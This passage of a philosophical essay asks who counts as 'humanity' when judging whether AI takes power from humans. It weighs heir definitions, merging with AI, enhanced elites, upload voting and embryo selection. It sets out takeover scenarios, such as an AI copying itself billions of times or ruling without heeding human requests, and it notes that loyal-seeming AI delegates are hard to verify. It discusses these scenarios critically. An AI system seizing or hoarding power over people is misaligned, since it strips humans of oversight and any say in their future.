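It might help to add that humanity holds power only if its members share it, since one AI system ruling over eight billion people would then count as a loss. But so would one human ruling over them, and it would no longer matter whether the ruler belonged to humanity. The AI system could also make ten billion copies of itself and share power among them. Most members of humanity would then have a say, but none of the people alive before the takeover would.

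Bostrom and Ord could fairly reply that they were defining existential risk, not disempowerment. Under the wide definition, they can still condemn a takeover that makes the future worse. If an AI system turned the world into a permanent prison, for example, it would destroy humanity's potential, and both could call that an existential catastrophe.

The harder case is an AI system that governs well. Like the wise aliens that Williams imagines, it might create an excellent future without considering what any human asked for. Some people would welcome this and others would resist it, but both should be able to agree that humans had given up their power. If "humanity" includes the AI system, they can't say that humanity gave up its power.

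### Requiring a human mind or human values

Defenders of the wide view could answer the objection by including only heirs that descend from particular human minds. An upload made from the brain of a woman born in 1970 would qualify, but an AI system trained on millions of people's writing would not. Humanity would then keep power in the 2100 case but lose it if an ordinary AI system took over.

This rule gives the same answer as most people in the simple cases, but children complicate it. Children aren't copies of a parent's mind, so the rule has to allow heirs by birth as well as by copying. Its defenders then need to explain why birth and copying count when design does not. The rule would exclude Danaher's artificial offspring, even if people had raised them as their own.

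Mixed cases are difficult too. Engineers might replace an upload part by part until none of the original woman's memories or character remained, though the result would still descend from her mind. Another company might happen to design an AI system with exactly her memories and character. If only descent counted, humanity would keep power if the altered upload ruled but lose it if the system that resembled her did. A defender could reply that origins matter elsewhere, since a perfect forgery of a Vermeer is not a Vermeer. Even so, descent alone is a weak reason to count the altered upload. The case for counting an unaltered upload depends partly on whether uploading preserves the person.

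Shared values might be a better test of whether a successor counts as humanity. Ord's phrase "rightful heirs" suggests a test like this, because he excludes successors that could not fulfil humanity's potential. An AI system that cared about justice, friendship and knowledge could then count as part of humanity, but one that wanted to cover the planet with useless machinery would not, whatever its origin.

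But humans do not all share the same values. If values decide who belongs to humanity, a cruel human dictator may not belong, in which case humanity loses power when he takes over. Requiring only artificial beings to share certain values may be reasonable, but birth would still decide membership for everyone else. Hanson's argument about descendants also suggests that if heirs must share today's values, people born in the distant future may not qualify, even if AI plays no part.

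It may also be impossible to apply the test in advance. Roden argues that nobody can know what posthuman lives would be like, or whether they would be good, until some posthumans exist. He concludes that people have an interest in making posthumans or becoming posthuman to find out. He answers the objection that this is reckless by arguing that a rule against every technology with uncertain long-term effects would forbid almost any technological decision, and that precaution should require reasonable evidence of harm. This reply is less reassuring when the experiment involves power, because people who discovered that their heirs were not rightful ones only after those heirs had taken control might be unable to act on what they had learned.

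Even if an AI system passed the test, shared values would not give anyone else influence. It might value friendship as people do and arrange the world accordingly, but refuse to change its plans when asked. It might also care about welfare as much as Shiller does and decide, by the reasoning he published, that the planet's resources would do more good for artificial creatures than for humans.

### Separate words for value and power

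A simpler solution is to use a wide definition of humanity for judging whether the future is good and a narrow one for judging who holds power. The wide definition includes any heirs whose lives and achievements people have reason to value. The narrow one could include only biological humans, or only the people alive at the time of a takeover and their children. By these definitions, the biological humans of 2100 have lost power to the uploads, but the future may still be going well.

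Ord already needs a distinction like this. When he says that other beings will have the future only if "we" choose it, "we" can't include those beings, because they don't exist yet. Present humans must be able to make that choice, and to refuse. Bostrom's FAQ also supports a narrow account of power, since it describes a world in which people may stay unenhanced and others respect their choice. An account of power therefore has to make it possible to tell whether those people still have enough influence to protect that choice, even if enhanced uploads are doing well on humanity's behalf.

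The distinction also allows for a voluntary handover. When a farmer passes her land to her daughter, the farm stays in the family, but the farmer no longer decides what to plant, and she may be delighted about that. Similarly, humans could knowingly give up power to heirs they admired, and an observer could call that both a loss of human power and a good outcome. The observer couldn't say both if "humanity" were defined to include the heirs, because then humanity would have kept its power, or if every loss of power were treated as a disaster.

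The drawback is that someone still has to draw the narrow line, which raises the same problems with implants and gradual change as the biological definition. Uploads might also object to being left out. An upload who remembered growing up in Leeds could reasonably dispute a newspaper story in 2100 saying that humans had lost power. The newspaper could avoid the argument by reporting that biological humans had lost nearly all their influence and that uploads now held it, without saying which of them was humanity.

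## The view that merging with AI keeps humans in control

The biological view and the heirs view both concern beings that might take over from present-day people. People who favour merging with AI hope that nobody will have to take over, because anything a person achieved while joined to an AI system would be a human's achievement.

### Buterin's case for human superintelligence

Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who created the blockchain Ethereum, makes one of the fullest cases for merging in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He welcomes new technology in general but argues that people have to choose its direction, because the pursuit of profit won't lead to a good one.

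Buterin expects somebody to eventually build a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human. In the essay's passage on merging, he says only a very powerful world government could prevent this, because it would have to find every small group working with a few laptops and graphics chips. He argues that such an AI might think a thousand times faster than people, and that no group of humans using tools with their hands could keep up with it.

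In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin said that superintelligent AI might kill everyone, or that a totalitarian government might use it to control everyone. Even if people avoided both, he thinks they would live as pets, with no say in the future. He expects that anyone who insisted on making their own decisions would lose to rivals who handed all of theirs to machines. Since he expects superintelligence to run the world, he thinks the remaining choice is whether it will be AI or human, and that people can keep their agency only if it is human.

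Buterin starts with how people already work with computers. Someone who types a question, waits and reads the answer can step in every few seconds at best. He says a brain-computer interface could cut that interval to milliseconds and make it easier to have a computer gather facts, suggest ideas or carry out a plan. A shorter loop gives the person more chances to change course. An architect who could steer a design as each wall appeared would shape much more of it than one who could only accept the finished design or send it back.

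Biological improvements to the brain could come alongside the implants, and uploading might eventually combine the two. Buterin admits that these later stages "get weird". He also thinks uploaded people could protect themselves by keeping backups.

Wiblin isn't convinced that life as a pet would be so bad. He enjoyed his childhood without understanding what the adults were doing, and thinks he could enjoy living like that again. Buterin replies that many people worth over ten million dollars keep working when they could retire in luxury. Wiblin points out that the news covers those people and not the ones who are content with a quiet family life. This disagreement matters for whether anyone should want to merge, but humans living as pets would have no influence even if they were content.

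In the interview, Buterin said that he could be "totally wrong" about the route and that people should probably explore about ten paths at once. More recently, he has still wanted to keep the feedback loop between humans and AIs short. ForkLog reported that in February 2026 he rejected a future in which AI leaves everyone "retired". Ten days later, he criticised a developer who had described an AI agent that could earn money, improve itself and copy itself. According to ForkLog, he objected to "lengthening the feedback distance".

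That May, in *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026) discussed the risks of relying too much on automated systems and the value of thinking for oneself. This is in some tension with the 2023 essay, which recommends implants partly because they would save mental effort. Buterin could answer that people with implants would be spared the effort of looking things up but would still have to make their own decisions. But people may accept recommendations more readily when they are easy to get.

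### Sutskever's answer to the passive owner

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, discussed merging with AI on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. He first suggested that companies build AI that cares about all sentient life. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that AIs, perhaps trillions of them, would eventually make up most sentient beings, so building such AI might be a poor way to keep humans in control.

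Sutskever accepted that it might not be the best criterion. He thinks things could go well for quite some time if the first very powerful systems cared about people, but he doubts any arrangement would last. Governments and political structures work for a while and then stop. A generous income for everyone, paid out of what AI produces, would depend on one of these structures.

Another possibility Sutskever considers is giving every person an AI that does their bidding. It would earn money for its owner, argue for her interests in politics and send her a short progress report. She would read it and tell the AI to keep up the good work. Sutskever calls this "a precarious place to be in", because she no longer takes part herself. His worry applies equally to the AI delegates that Kulveit and colleagues propose. Even if a delegate were perfectly loyal, its owner might be unable to tell.

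Sutskever's solution is for people to become part AI with "Neuralink++", an imagined successor to the implants made by Elon Musk's company Neuralink. The AI's understanding would pass to the person "wholesale", so if the AI was negotiating a contract, the person would be fully involved in the negotiation. He introduced the idea by saying, "I don't like this solution, but it is a solution."

The proposal deals with the owner's ignorance, which is part of the problem. The minister who signs all her AI adviser's drafts would at least know what she was signing. But understanding a decision is different from making it. If a computer were playing chess in someone's name, she could understand every move without choosing any of them. To choose them, she would also need to be able to stop the computer and to have her own preferences about where the pieces should go.

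### Altman and Musk

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gives a different reason for merging in his 2017 blog post *The Merge*. He argues that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He would rather have "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else", and calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he guesses, humans will be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software.

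This is an argument for peace between humans and machines, and it could succeed without humans being in control. Altman uses the word "merge" very broadly, to cover anything from electrodes in the brain to everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. He thinks merging had already begun by 2017, because phones direct what people do, social media feeds determine how they feel and search engines shape what they think. He admits that he found the algorithms' influence very hard to resist. If this is merging, the early signs are that it weakens people's control.

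Altman later wrote, in a 2025 post quoted by TechRadar, that "the merge happens slowly". In May 2026, he said that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them". Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, doubts that statement, partly because Altman told The New Yorker in 2016 that he would love people to have their brains uploaded to the cloud. Torres regards uploads as a new species, so on this view uploading everyone would replace humanity even if each upload remembered being human.

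Torres is less fair in claiming that Altman's best case has most people enslaved and then eliminated. In the 2017 post, Altman hopes for a single team that looks after all its members, but he doesn't explain how everyone would join it.

Musk presents merging as a way to keep up with AI. At a Neuralink event in 2019, he argued that even a benign AI would leave people behind, and that a fast enough connection to the brain would give them the option of going along for the ride. Going along for the ride falls short of being in control. Torres also reports Musk's claim that biological intelligence will soon make up less than 1% of all intelligence on Earth. If merged people had a similar ratio of biological to machine intelligence, the machine part would do nearly all of their thinking.

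Musk and Altman both have a commercial interest in brain-computer interfaces. Musk co-founded Neuralink, which makes them. *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026), a blog post critical of Altman, notes that OpenAI led an investment in Altman's own brain-computer interface company, Merge Labs, in January 2026. Altman had been talking about merging for almost a decade by then, so he probably didn't adopt the idea to sell implants. Still, OpenAI could now profit both from the AI that threatens to leave people behind and from a device for keeping up with it. Sutskever also runs an AI company, but the implant he named is made by Neuralink.

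### Chalmers's four options

The philosopher David Chalmers made a case for merging in 2010, before OpenAI or Neuralink existed. He listed four options for humans in a world with superintelligent machines: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. In isolation, humans have little or no contact with the machines. In inferiority, humans live alongside the machines as lesser beings. In integration, humans become superintelligent themselves, by enhancing their brains or by uploading.

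Chalmers preferred integration. Extinction is plainly bad for humans, isolation would cut them off from most new discoveries, and inferiority could make their own efforts seem much less significant. Buterin's pets and Sutskever's owners with their cheerful reports are examples of inferiority. Bales's flourishing Earth, in a galaxy run by AI systems, is closer to isolation.

Chalmers argues by elimination, so his conclusion depends on his list of options being complete. He was asking what people should hope for once superintelligent machines existed, so he did not need to include a future in which nobody builds them, but someone deciding today what to build does. The options could also be mixed. A few thousand people might integrate while everyone else became inferior to them, and it would be misleading to say that humanity had chosen integration.

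### Human aims and machine means

For merging to keep humans in control, the human part of the merged person has to set the aims and leave the machine part to work out how to achieve them. For example, a woman might want her town to be safe from floods. Her AI system would model the river, compare designs for a barrier and negotiate with the builders, while she decided how much of the old harbour she was willing to lose. Buterin's description of the result as human superintelligence depends on this division of labour. If the machine part also decided what she wanted, the result would be AI superintelligence, even though a human was part of it.

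Just after Sutskever described his proposal, Patel pointed to a precedent in the human brain, where old parts still direct much newer and more intelligent ones. In his example, the brainstem creates a drive to find a successful mate. The cortex serves that drive by working out what success means in a modern city, which the brainstem can't do. A merged person's whole brain might similarly direct her AI system, despite being less intelligent.

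Sutskever's response shows why this is only modest comfort. He finds it mysterious how evolution made people care about something as abstract as social standing, which they can't sense directly as they can a smell. He once speculated that the genome marks activity in fixed places in the brain as important, but he rejects that explanation because some people lose half their brain in childhood and all the usual regions develop in the remaining half. Engineers who wanted an implant to serve a person's aims as faithfully as the cortex serves the brainstem would be copying a mechanism that nobody understands.

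The cortex also belongs to the same person as the brainstem, whereas a company might own the machine part of a merged person. If the company changed its model, the judgement of millions of people could change slightly overnight. Torres asks who would own the computers that digital minds ran on, and the same question applies to implants.

The kind of AI model Buterin prefers would help merged humans keep control. Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Slams Agentic AI Models, Prefers Open-Weight AI Models Instead* reports that he favours open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, with strong tools for editing them. He was still arguing for wider access to such models in December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands*. A merged person who ran her own copy would not have to worry about the company's next update. But she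 could still come to want whatever the model kept recommending. Experiments could partly settle whether people in joined systems really make the decisions.

### Russell's objection

The computer scientist Stuart Russell objects that if people need brain surgery just to survive their own technology, they have probably made a mistake. The objection applies even if implants work perfectly, because a society that noticed the problem in time could have built AI that didn't force anyone to have one.

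The usual reply is that the technology may come anyway. Altman wrote in 2017 that the process "probably cannot be stopped". *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that effective limits on AI would require unprecedented government surveillance and coercion. It predicts that people will need an "accelerated fusion of man and machine" to keep their hold on the world. Buterin's point about small groups with graphics chips is similar.

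The strength of this reply depends on what it takes to build a superintelligent AI. If a few people could do it on ordinary hardware, Buterin would be right that only a very intrusive government could stop them. But Sutskever talks about computing clusters the size of continents, which governments could watch much more easily than laptops. The reply is also more convincing from some people than from others. A schoolteacher who expects superintelligent AI can't prevent it and may sensibly ask how to live with it, but the head of OpenAI is helping to decide whether it arrives.

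Even if Russell is right about the mistake, merging could still be the best option left. But if nobody can stop people from building superintelligent AI, probably nobody could stop them from building it without a human part. Wiblin, who raised this problem with Buterin, expects the human part to slow the system down, so the competition that pushes people to adopt AI would also push them to drop the human. Buterin thinks human intelligence may stay useful for longer than that, but he concedes that competition could eventually select against it. Wiblin concludes that merging would work only if someone could ban purely artificial systems and insist on hybrids. A government strong enough to enforce that ban could probably have prevented the situation that made merging seem necessary.

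## The view that power must stay with the unenhanced majority

Some people think influence belongs to humanity only if most people have some of it. On this view, the influence of an enhanced few is not humanity's, even if all of them are human, just as a village does not own its only well if one family does. They would say humanity had lost power if forty thousand gene-edited people ruled, or if a few thousand people merged with AI systems and left everyone else behind.

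Bales would disagree with this view, since he thinks humanity keeps its influence even under a single human dictator. Defenders of the view can reply that disempowerment concerns what humans can do collectively, and that a dictator's wishes are very weak evidence of what billions of other people want.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. In 2100, 10 billion biological humans share the world with uploads and AI systems, and influence over what happens divides up like this:

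| Group | Number | Share of all influence | Total for this group and those above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unenhanced people | 9.9 billion | 10% | 10% |
| Enhanced people | 100 million | 40% | 50% |
| Uploads | not specified | 20% | 70% |
| AI systems | not specified | 30% | 100% |

Someone who identifies humanity with the unenhanced majority would put humanity's share at 10%. Someone who counts all biological humans would put it at 50%, and someone who also counts uploads as heirs would put it at 70%. Someone who counts every moral agent that humans have created would put it at 100%, if the AI systems are moral agents. All four could agree on every figure in the first three columns.

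The gap between individuals is much larger than the gap between groups:

(40% ÷ 100 million) ÷ (10% ÷ 9.9 billion) = 396

One enhanced person therefore has 396 times the influence of an unenhanced one. The 50% total for biological humans doesn't show this inequality, because it would be the same if all 10 billion had equal influence. Sienicki and Sienicki represent human agency as a number from 0 to 1, and acknowledge that this measure similarly doesn't show how influence is distributed among people or which decisions people can still contest.

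Changing the definition of humanity can also hide a loss of power. Suppose an international agency reports humanity's share of influence every few decades. In 2060, nobody has enhanced or uploaded themselves yet. People hold 70% of all influence and AI systems hold 30%, so the agency reports 70%. By 2100, uploads have persuaded the agency, perhaps with good arguments, that they are human too. Uploads hold 20%, enhanced biological humans hold 40% and unenhanced humans hold 10%, so the agency reports 70% again. Readers conclude that nothing has changed, although the unenhanced share has fallen from 70% to 10%.

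To reveal the problem, the agency would have to apply its old definition to the new data, which would show a fall from 70% to 50%. Recalculating the 2060 figure under the new definition wouldn't help, because there were no uploads that year and both definitions give 70%. Even the fall to 50% would miss most of what happened to the unenhanced, which the agency could show only by publishing the separate rows.

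A table of shares also simplifies real influence. If a cheque needs two signatures, either person can stop the payment, so each has a great deal of influence over it and their shares don't add up neatly. A share can overstate influence too. Suppose the shares in the table were votes in a council, and each group voted as a block. The enhanced could then pass anything that either the uploads or the AI systems supported, and the votes of the unenhanced would make no difference.

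### What enhanced people might do to everyone else

In *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002), Annas, Andrews and Isasi give one reason to care about the gap between enhanced and unenhanced people. They argue that human rights depend on people recognising each other as fundamentally the same, and that a new species or subspecies of humans would undermine this. They propose an international treaty to ban reproductive cloning and inheritable genetic changes.

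Annas and his colleagues expect cloning to lead to attempts at making "better" children. If these succeeded, the result might resemble the future Lee Silver predicts, in which humanity splits into the "GenRich" and the "naturals". Annas's group thinks posthumans would probably see ordinary people as inferior, even as savages, and fit for slavery or slaughter. Ordinary people might see this coming and kill the posthumans first. The proposed treaty therefore states that a new species could easily lead to genocide and slavery.

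This prediction is stronger than the evidence for it. Nobody has observed how radically enhanced people behave, and humans have committed slavery and genocide against other humans. Those atrocities show that a group with enough power can persuade itself that other people don't count, but they also suggest that preventing a new species would not be enough to protect the majority. The treaty would also leave a large gap, because it covers cloning and inheritable changes but not implants or drugs. The 100 million enhanced people in the example could have gained all their abilities without breaking it.

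*Humanism for personhood*, an essay from IEET, a think tank sympathetic to transhumanism, gives a different response. It argues that rights and citizenship should belong to persons, whatever their species, and calls the opposing view "human-racism". If people accepted this argument, a split in the species would not take away either side's rights. However, the principle would protect people only if those with power respected it, and Annas and his colleagues doubt that posthumans would.

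Their argument about who should decide is more persuasive because it does not depend on predicting how posthumans would behave. They say that no scientist, company or nation has the right to redesign humans, and that only a body representing everyone on the planet should make such a decision. The only current candidate they can think of is the United Nations. This would give the unenhanced majority its say while it still includes everyone. In the example, by contrast, the unenhanced would have to reclaim influence from people who already had four times as much as they did.

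### Whether more ability brings higher moral status

Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, raises a worry that would remain even if enhanced people treated everyone else as they should. A being's moral status is how much it counts morally in its own right, compared with other beings. Most people think a cat has some moral status and a person has more, so a rescuer who could save only one of them from a fire should save the person. Agar thinks that enough enhancement could produce "post-persons", who would have a higher moral status than people have now. He fears that post-persons might correctly claim to matter more than everyone else.

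The philosopher Allen Buchanan argues against this possibility in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). On the account he favours, a person is a being who can reason about what to do, hold others to account and answer to them in turn. He treats personhood as a threshold, so it makes no difference how well someone does these things. A brilliant judge does not count for more than a witness who struggles to follow the questions. If a woman tripled her powers of reasoning, Buchanan thinks she would presumably be, in words that Agar quotes, "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being".

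Agar replies that there could be another threshold further up. He compares moral status to a language school that sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish. Small differences between intermediate students don't affect which class they are in, but a student who improves enough moves up. Similarly, the differences between people alive today may be too small to affect their moral status, while a much larger difference would.

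Buchanan finds this unconvincing unless someone can describe the higher threshold, though he admits that being unable to imagine one doesn't prove there isn't one. Agar argues that ordinary people should expect to be unable to describe it. If post-persons owe their status to a kind of reasoning, anyone who properly understood that reasoning could do it, at least haltingly, and would be a post-person too.

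Agar argues from a pattern that a moral status higher than that of persons probably exists. Rocks have no moral status, sentient animals have some and persons have more. Since reasoning can improve without limit, he thinks it would be surprising if persons had the highest possible status. He admits that three cases are a small basis for a prediction, but notes that people who search for intelligent aliens have only one inhabited planet as evidence.

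The three cases may not form a series. Cats differ from rocks because they can feel, and people differ from cats because they can ask for reasons and give them. A further step seems to require another new capacity, and a large improvement in an old one may not be enough. Agar can reply that ordinary people wouldn't recognise the new capacity, but this makes his claim very hard to test.

It also creates a political problem. Agar says people should defer to the moral judgement of sincere beings who are cognitively superior to them, much as he believes mathematicians who tell him that 0.999… equals 1. But unlike mathematicians, who gain nothing when he agrees with them, enhanced rulers would gain a great deal if everyone else accepted that they mattered more, and the unenhanced would have no way to check whether the rulers were sincere.

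If Agar is right, the unenhanced could lose their protection against being sacrificed for others, as well as their influence. He builds on the philosopher Jeff McMahan's argument that in an extreme emergency it can be right to sacrifice a few people to save a great many. If post-persons existed, ordinary people would be the better candidates for sacrifice. Agar adds that post-persons might be entitled to sacrifice ordinary people for large benefits. Doctors may not perform lethal experiments on one person to cure others, but they do perform them on monkeys. Agar suspects that people have this protection only because nothing has a higher status than they do. Post-persons might then experiment on ordinary people, whose bodies would be similar enough to make the results useful.

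Ordinary people might not receive the treatments that came out of these experiments. Agar points out that hospitals would not put a rhesus monkey ahead of a human patient on a waiting list for Parkinson's therapy, even though monkeys suffered in the research. He concludes that people should avoid creating post-persons. In his view, nobody has a duty to create them, and beings who don't exist have no needs that could take precedence over anyone's.

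If Buchanan is right about the threshold, it rules all of this out, but it does not give anyone influence. People in an occupied country have the same moral status as the occupying soldiers but may have no say in how those soldiers govern. In the example, the unenhanced could be the moral equals of the enhanced and still have only 10% of the influence.

### Education and wealth already divide people

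Buchanan also warns against assuming that an enhancement must be "especially profound in its effects" because it involves biomedical technology, as *The case for biotechnological exceptionalism* quotes him. Brennan notes that education, diet and caffeine are established ways of enhancing people. Access to them is also unequal, since some children have private tutors and others leave school at twelve to work.

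In *Moral Enhancement*, Thomas Douglas mentions the common worries that people who make themselves more intelligent might out-compete the unenhanced for jobs or discriminate against them for being less intelligent. University graduates already out-compete people without degrees, and sometimes discriminate against them. Wealth can create even larger gaps. The owner of a national newspaper may well have hundreds of times the influence of one of its readers, but few people would conclude that humanity has lost power as a result.

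Defenders of this view could accept the comparison and say that influence held by a rich or educated few isn't humanity's influence either. This would be consistent, but small groups of nobles, priests and landowners ran most societies for most of recorded history. It would therefore mean that humanity has rarely held power, and that AI and enhancement could take little of it away.

Kulveit and colleagues would give a better answer, which is that earlier elites needed everyone else, so even people without a vote had some influence. A majority can also use the law to take back some of the influence that comes with money, by taxing it or breaking up a monopoly. The law can't redistribute an enhanced person's memory, although it can tax what she earns.

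This answer makes enhancement itself less important. If a hundred unenhanced billionaires owned all the AI systems and no longer needed workers or soldiers, the majority would be no better off than under an enhanced elite. Giving surgeons implants that steadied their concentration might barely change the balance of power. The majority should worry about a few people, enhanced or not, who no longer need anyone else and whom nobody can remove. Enhancement matters because it could help produce such people, and because parents could pass some kinds on to their children without any decision that a court or parliament could review.

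### Copies and votes

Uploads are a further problem for anyone who wants power to stay with a majority, because they can copy themselves. The post *Ideas wanted*, on the forum LessWrong, asks what would happen to "one person, one vote" if one person could be copied repeatedly.

If every copy has a vote, an upload who runs as a million copies has a million votes. Ten thousand such uploads would have 10 billion votes, as many as all the biological humans in the example. If each original person has only one vote, the same ten thousand uploads would have about one in every million votes, even though the number of minds and their opinions would be the same in both cases.

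The difference could become important quickly. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) explains that software can be copied as fast as someone can supply the hardware, so population changes that would take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of a lifetime. An owner could also delete a digital mind and immediately replace it with a fully developed copy of a newer one. If these minds could vote, a company that ran millions of them might change an election result by updating its software.

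*Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* describes a choice between giving up or modifying democracy and letting humans become a tiny minority of the electorate. If being human gives nobody greater political rights, people may even owe digital minds a large transfer of power. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue more generally in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that current human norms would not always be appropriate for minds so different from human ones.

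Giving each original person one vote, shared by any copies, seems harder to justify as the copies grow apart. It might work for copies that had existed for an hour, and Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. But suppose a woman uploads and makes one copy, and twenty years later one of them is a judge in Lima and the other designs bridges in Oslo, with different friends and opposite views on taxation. Making them share a vote would look like taking half a vote away from each of two people.

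A government could give a copy its own vote after it had lived separately for, say, eighteen years, but it would have to decide whether to count calendar years or the years the copy experienced. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could plausibly run thousands of times faster than human brains. At a thousand times human speed, a copy would experience eighteen years in less than a week. If the government counted calendar years, the copy would experience eighteen thousand years before it could vote.

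Another possibility is to reserve a fixed share of seats for uploads. An upload who made a million copies would then dilute other uploads' votes but no one else's. This protects biological humans, but it would be unfair to uploads if billions of ordinary people later uploaded and had to share the same few seats.

Copying uploads creates a problem for this view, because its defenders object to the enhanced elite for being a small minority. If every copy counts as a person, uploads could become the majority and the 9.9 billion unenhanced people the small minority. An argument based on numbers alone would then imply that power should pass to the uploads. To avoid this, defenders need another reason to protect the unenhanced, such as that they were there first and never agreed to be outnumbered.

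The summary also describes a bargain over resources, in which digital minds would get 99.99% and humans 0.01%. If the economy grew more than ten thousand times larger, that 0.01% would be worth more than everything people have today. Many people might accept, but the bargain would settle only what they owned, and they would still need some way to enforce it if the digital minds went back on it.

### Open access and the right to refuse

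If the problem is that only a few people are enhanced, governments could offer enhancement to everyone. Suppose that in the invented example all 9.9 billion unenhanced people accepted, and that biological humans as a group still held 50% of all influence but now shared it equally. Each newly enhanced person would have about five times as much influence as before, and the defenders of the majority would have little to object to. The 100 million people who were enhanced earlier would each have one-eightieth of their former influence, which would give them a strong reason to delay the offer.

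Annas and colleagues dismiss equal access as "pie in the sky", because by their estimate fewer than ten percent of the world's people had access to contemporary medical care. Bostrom is more hopeful about equality. According to *‘Beyond’ Human Enhancement*, a paper on developing countries, he argues that drug companies should concentrate on cognitive enhancement because greater intelligence would eventually make Western liberal society more equal. Even if that happened, it would not help the many unenhanced people outside the West.

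Timing could exclude people even if enhancement were free. Brennan's gradual route relies partly on enhancement before birth or in early childhood, and he admits it would probably come too late for most transhumanists alive today to benefit from radical enhancement. Everyone else who was already an adult would miss out too. For decades, an enhanced younger generation would live alongside parents and grandparents who could never catch up, and whose taxes might have funded the programme.

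Open access also doesn't help people who don't want to be enhanced. They would need a right to refuse without losing influence, and a vote would not be enough to secure it. Even if the unenhanced in the example had equal votes, and so cast 99% of the votes of biological humans, they could still have only 10% of the influence, because other people and machines would draft the laws, run the companies and explain the options to voters. Competition might also put unenhanced people at such a disadvantage that few could realistically refuse enhancement.

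A more useful right would let the unenhanced block certain decisions. For instance, an assembly they elected might have to approve any change to voting rules, the treatment of people who refuse enhancement, or the assembly's own powers. Its members would need advisers they could trust and dismiss, since they might not fully understand every proposal. The assembly could misuse its power, perhaps by denying enhanced people a fair share of public money, so a court would have to hear complaints from both sides. This arrangement would give the unenhanced real influence over some important decisions, though nowhere near 99% of all influence.

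How well this would answer the objection depends on how many people stay unenhanced and why. If nearly everyone freely chose enhancement and a few million refused, it would be strange to say that humanity had lost power because most of it had changed. Protecting those who refused would be enough. If billions stayed unenhanced because they were too old or too poor, a right to refuse would be worth little to them, since they never had the option of enhancement.

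Parents would also refuse some enhancements for their children. If an enhancement worked only before birth, a child might later regret the parents' decision, whether they had accepted or refused, but couldn't reverse it. A right to refuse can protect adults who value their minds as they are, but it can't give their children the same choice.

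## Whether enhanced people could keep pace with AI

Arguments about an enhanced elite assume that enhanced people would have influence to share or keep. In the invented example, they hold 40% of the influence. But if AI systems became far more capable than any enhanced person, most of that 40% might pass to AI, and sharing the rest fairly would do little for humanity's power. Enhanced people could avoid this by improving about as fast as AI, or by securing their influence before AI overtakes them.

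In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that we cannot. They compare augmented humans to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, when Ford's Model T went on sale. A part-mechanical horse as fast as a racing car is possible in principle, but engineers would not have finished one before the car arrived, or at about the same time, even if they had started twenty years earlier.

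People can keep influence over something faster than they are, as a jockey does with a horse. But a jockey can see where the horse is going, and someone who can't follow what an AI system is doing is in a much weaker position. Enhancement is meant to help people follow it. Whether it could do so in time depends on how advanced enhancement and AI each are.

### Choosing embryos

Parents can already pay for tests that rank their embryos by predicted intelligence (Ishii 2026, *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*). A clinic fertilises several eggs, reads some of each embryo's DNA and calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score. The clinic doesn't edit any genes, so the child is one the couple could have had anyway.

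The expected gain is the product of two numbers:

gain = (expected best of *n* draws) × (spread of predicted scores among siblings)

The first number says how far above average the best of *n* embryos is likely to be, measured in standard deviations. For ten embryos it is about 1.54. The second depends on how good the predictor is. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so a predictor that explains 5% of the variance gives predictions with a standard deviation of 15 × √0.05, or about 3.4 points, across the population. Siblings are more alike than strangers. According to *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the genetic variance among them is half that of the population, which reduces the spread to about 2.4 points. The gain is therefore

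1.54 × 15 × √(0.05 ÷ 2) ≈ 3.6 IQ points

The 5% is only an assumption, and a recent estimate is much higher. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) compares siblings in two groups of 4,642 and 736 pairs. Comparing siblings matters because differences in family money or education could otherwise make a polygenic score look more predictive than it is. After correcting for the unreliability of short tests, the study finds a within-family association of about 0.45 between the score and general cognitive ability. Squaring 0.45 gives about 20%, and using that instead of 5% in the formula doubles the gain to about 7.3 points.

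| Number of embryos | Gain if the predictor explains 5% | Gain if it explains 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 points | 2.7 points |
| 5 | 2.8 points | 5.6 points |
| 10 | 3.6 points | 7.3 points |
| 100 | 5.9 points | 12.0 points |

Each additional embryo helps less than the one before, because a couple who already have ten are likely to have a good one. Better predictors will also help only up to a limit. *Embryo selection*, an analysis using data from 2016 and 2017, estimated that selecting among ten embryos with the best predictor then available would add about 3 IQ points, and that a perfect predictor based on the same kind of genetic data would add about 9. Better intelligence tests might raise that limit, but the 2026 estimate is already most of the way to 9 points.

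The gain in practice is likely to be less than 7.3 points. The score is part of a commercial product whose makers keep the full method private, so outsiders can't check its accuracy. It also works less well for some groups, including African Americans, for whom it keeps 66% of its effect. That would reduce their gain to about 4.8 points. *Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* adds that a score tested on today's adults may be less accurate for today's embryos, who will grow up in a different environment. If the embryo with the highest score doesn't lead to a birth, the parents have to use the one with the next highest.

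Even the full gain from embryo selection is small. A person who would have scored 100 on an IQ test would score about 107, ahead of 69% of people instead of half. An embryo chosen in 2026 will become a twenty-year-old in about 2047, and any further gain from selecting among that person's own embryos will take another generation. AI developers release new models several times a year. Even if AI's abilities doubled only once every two years, they would have doubled ten times before the child turned twenty.

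### Connecting brains to computers

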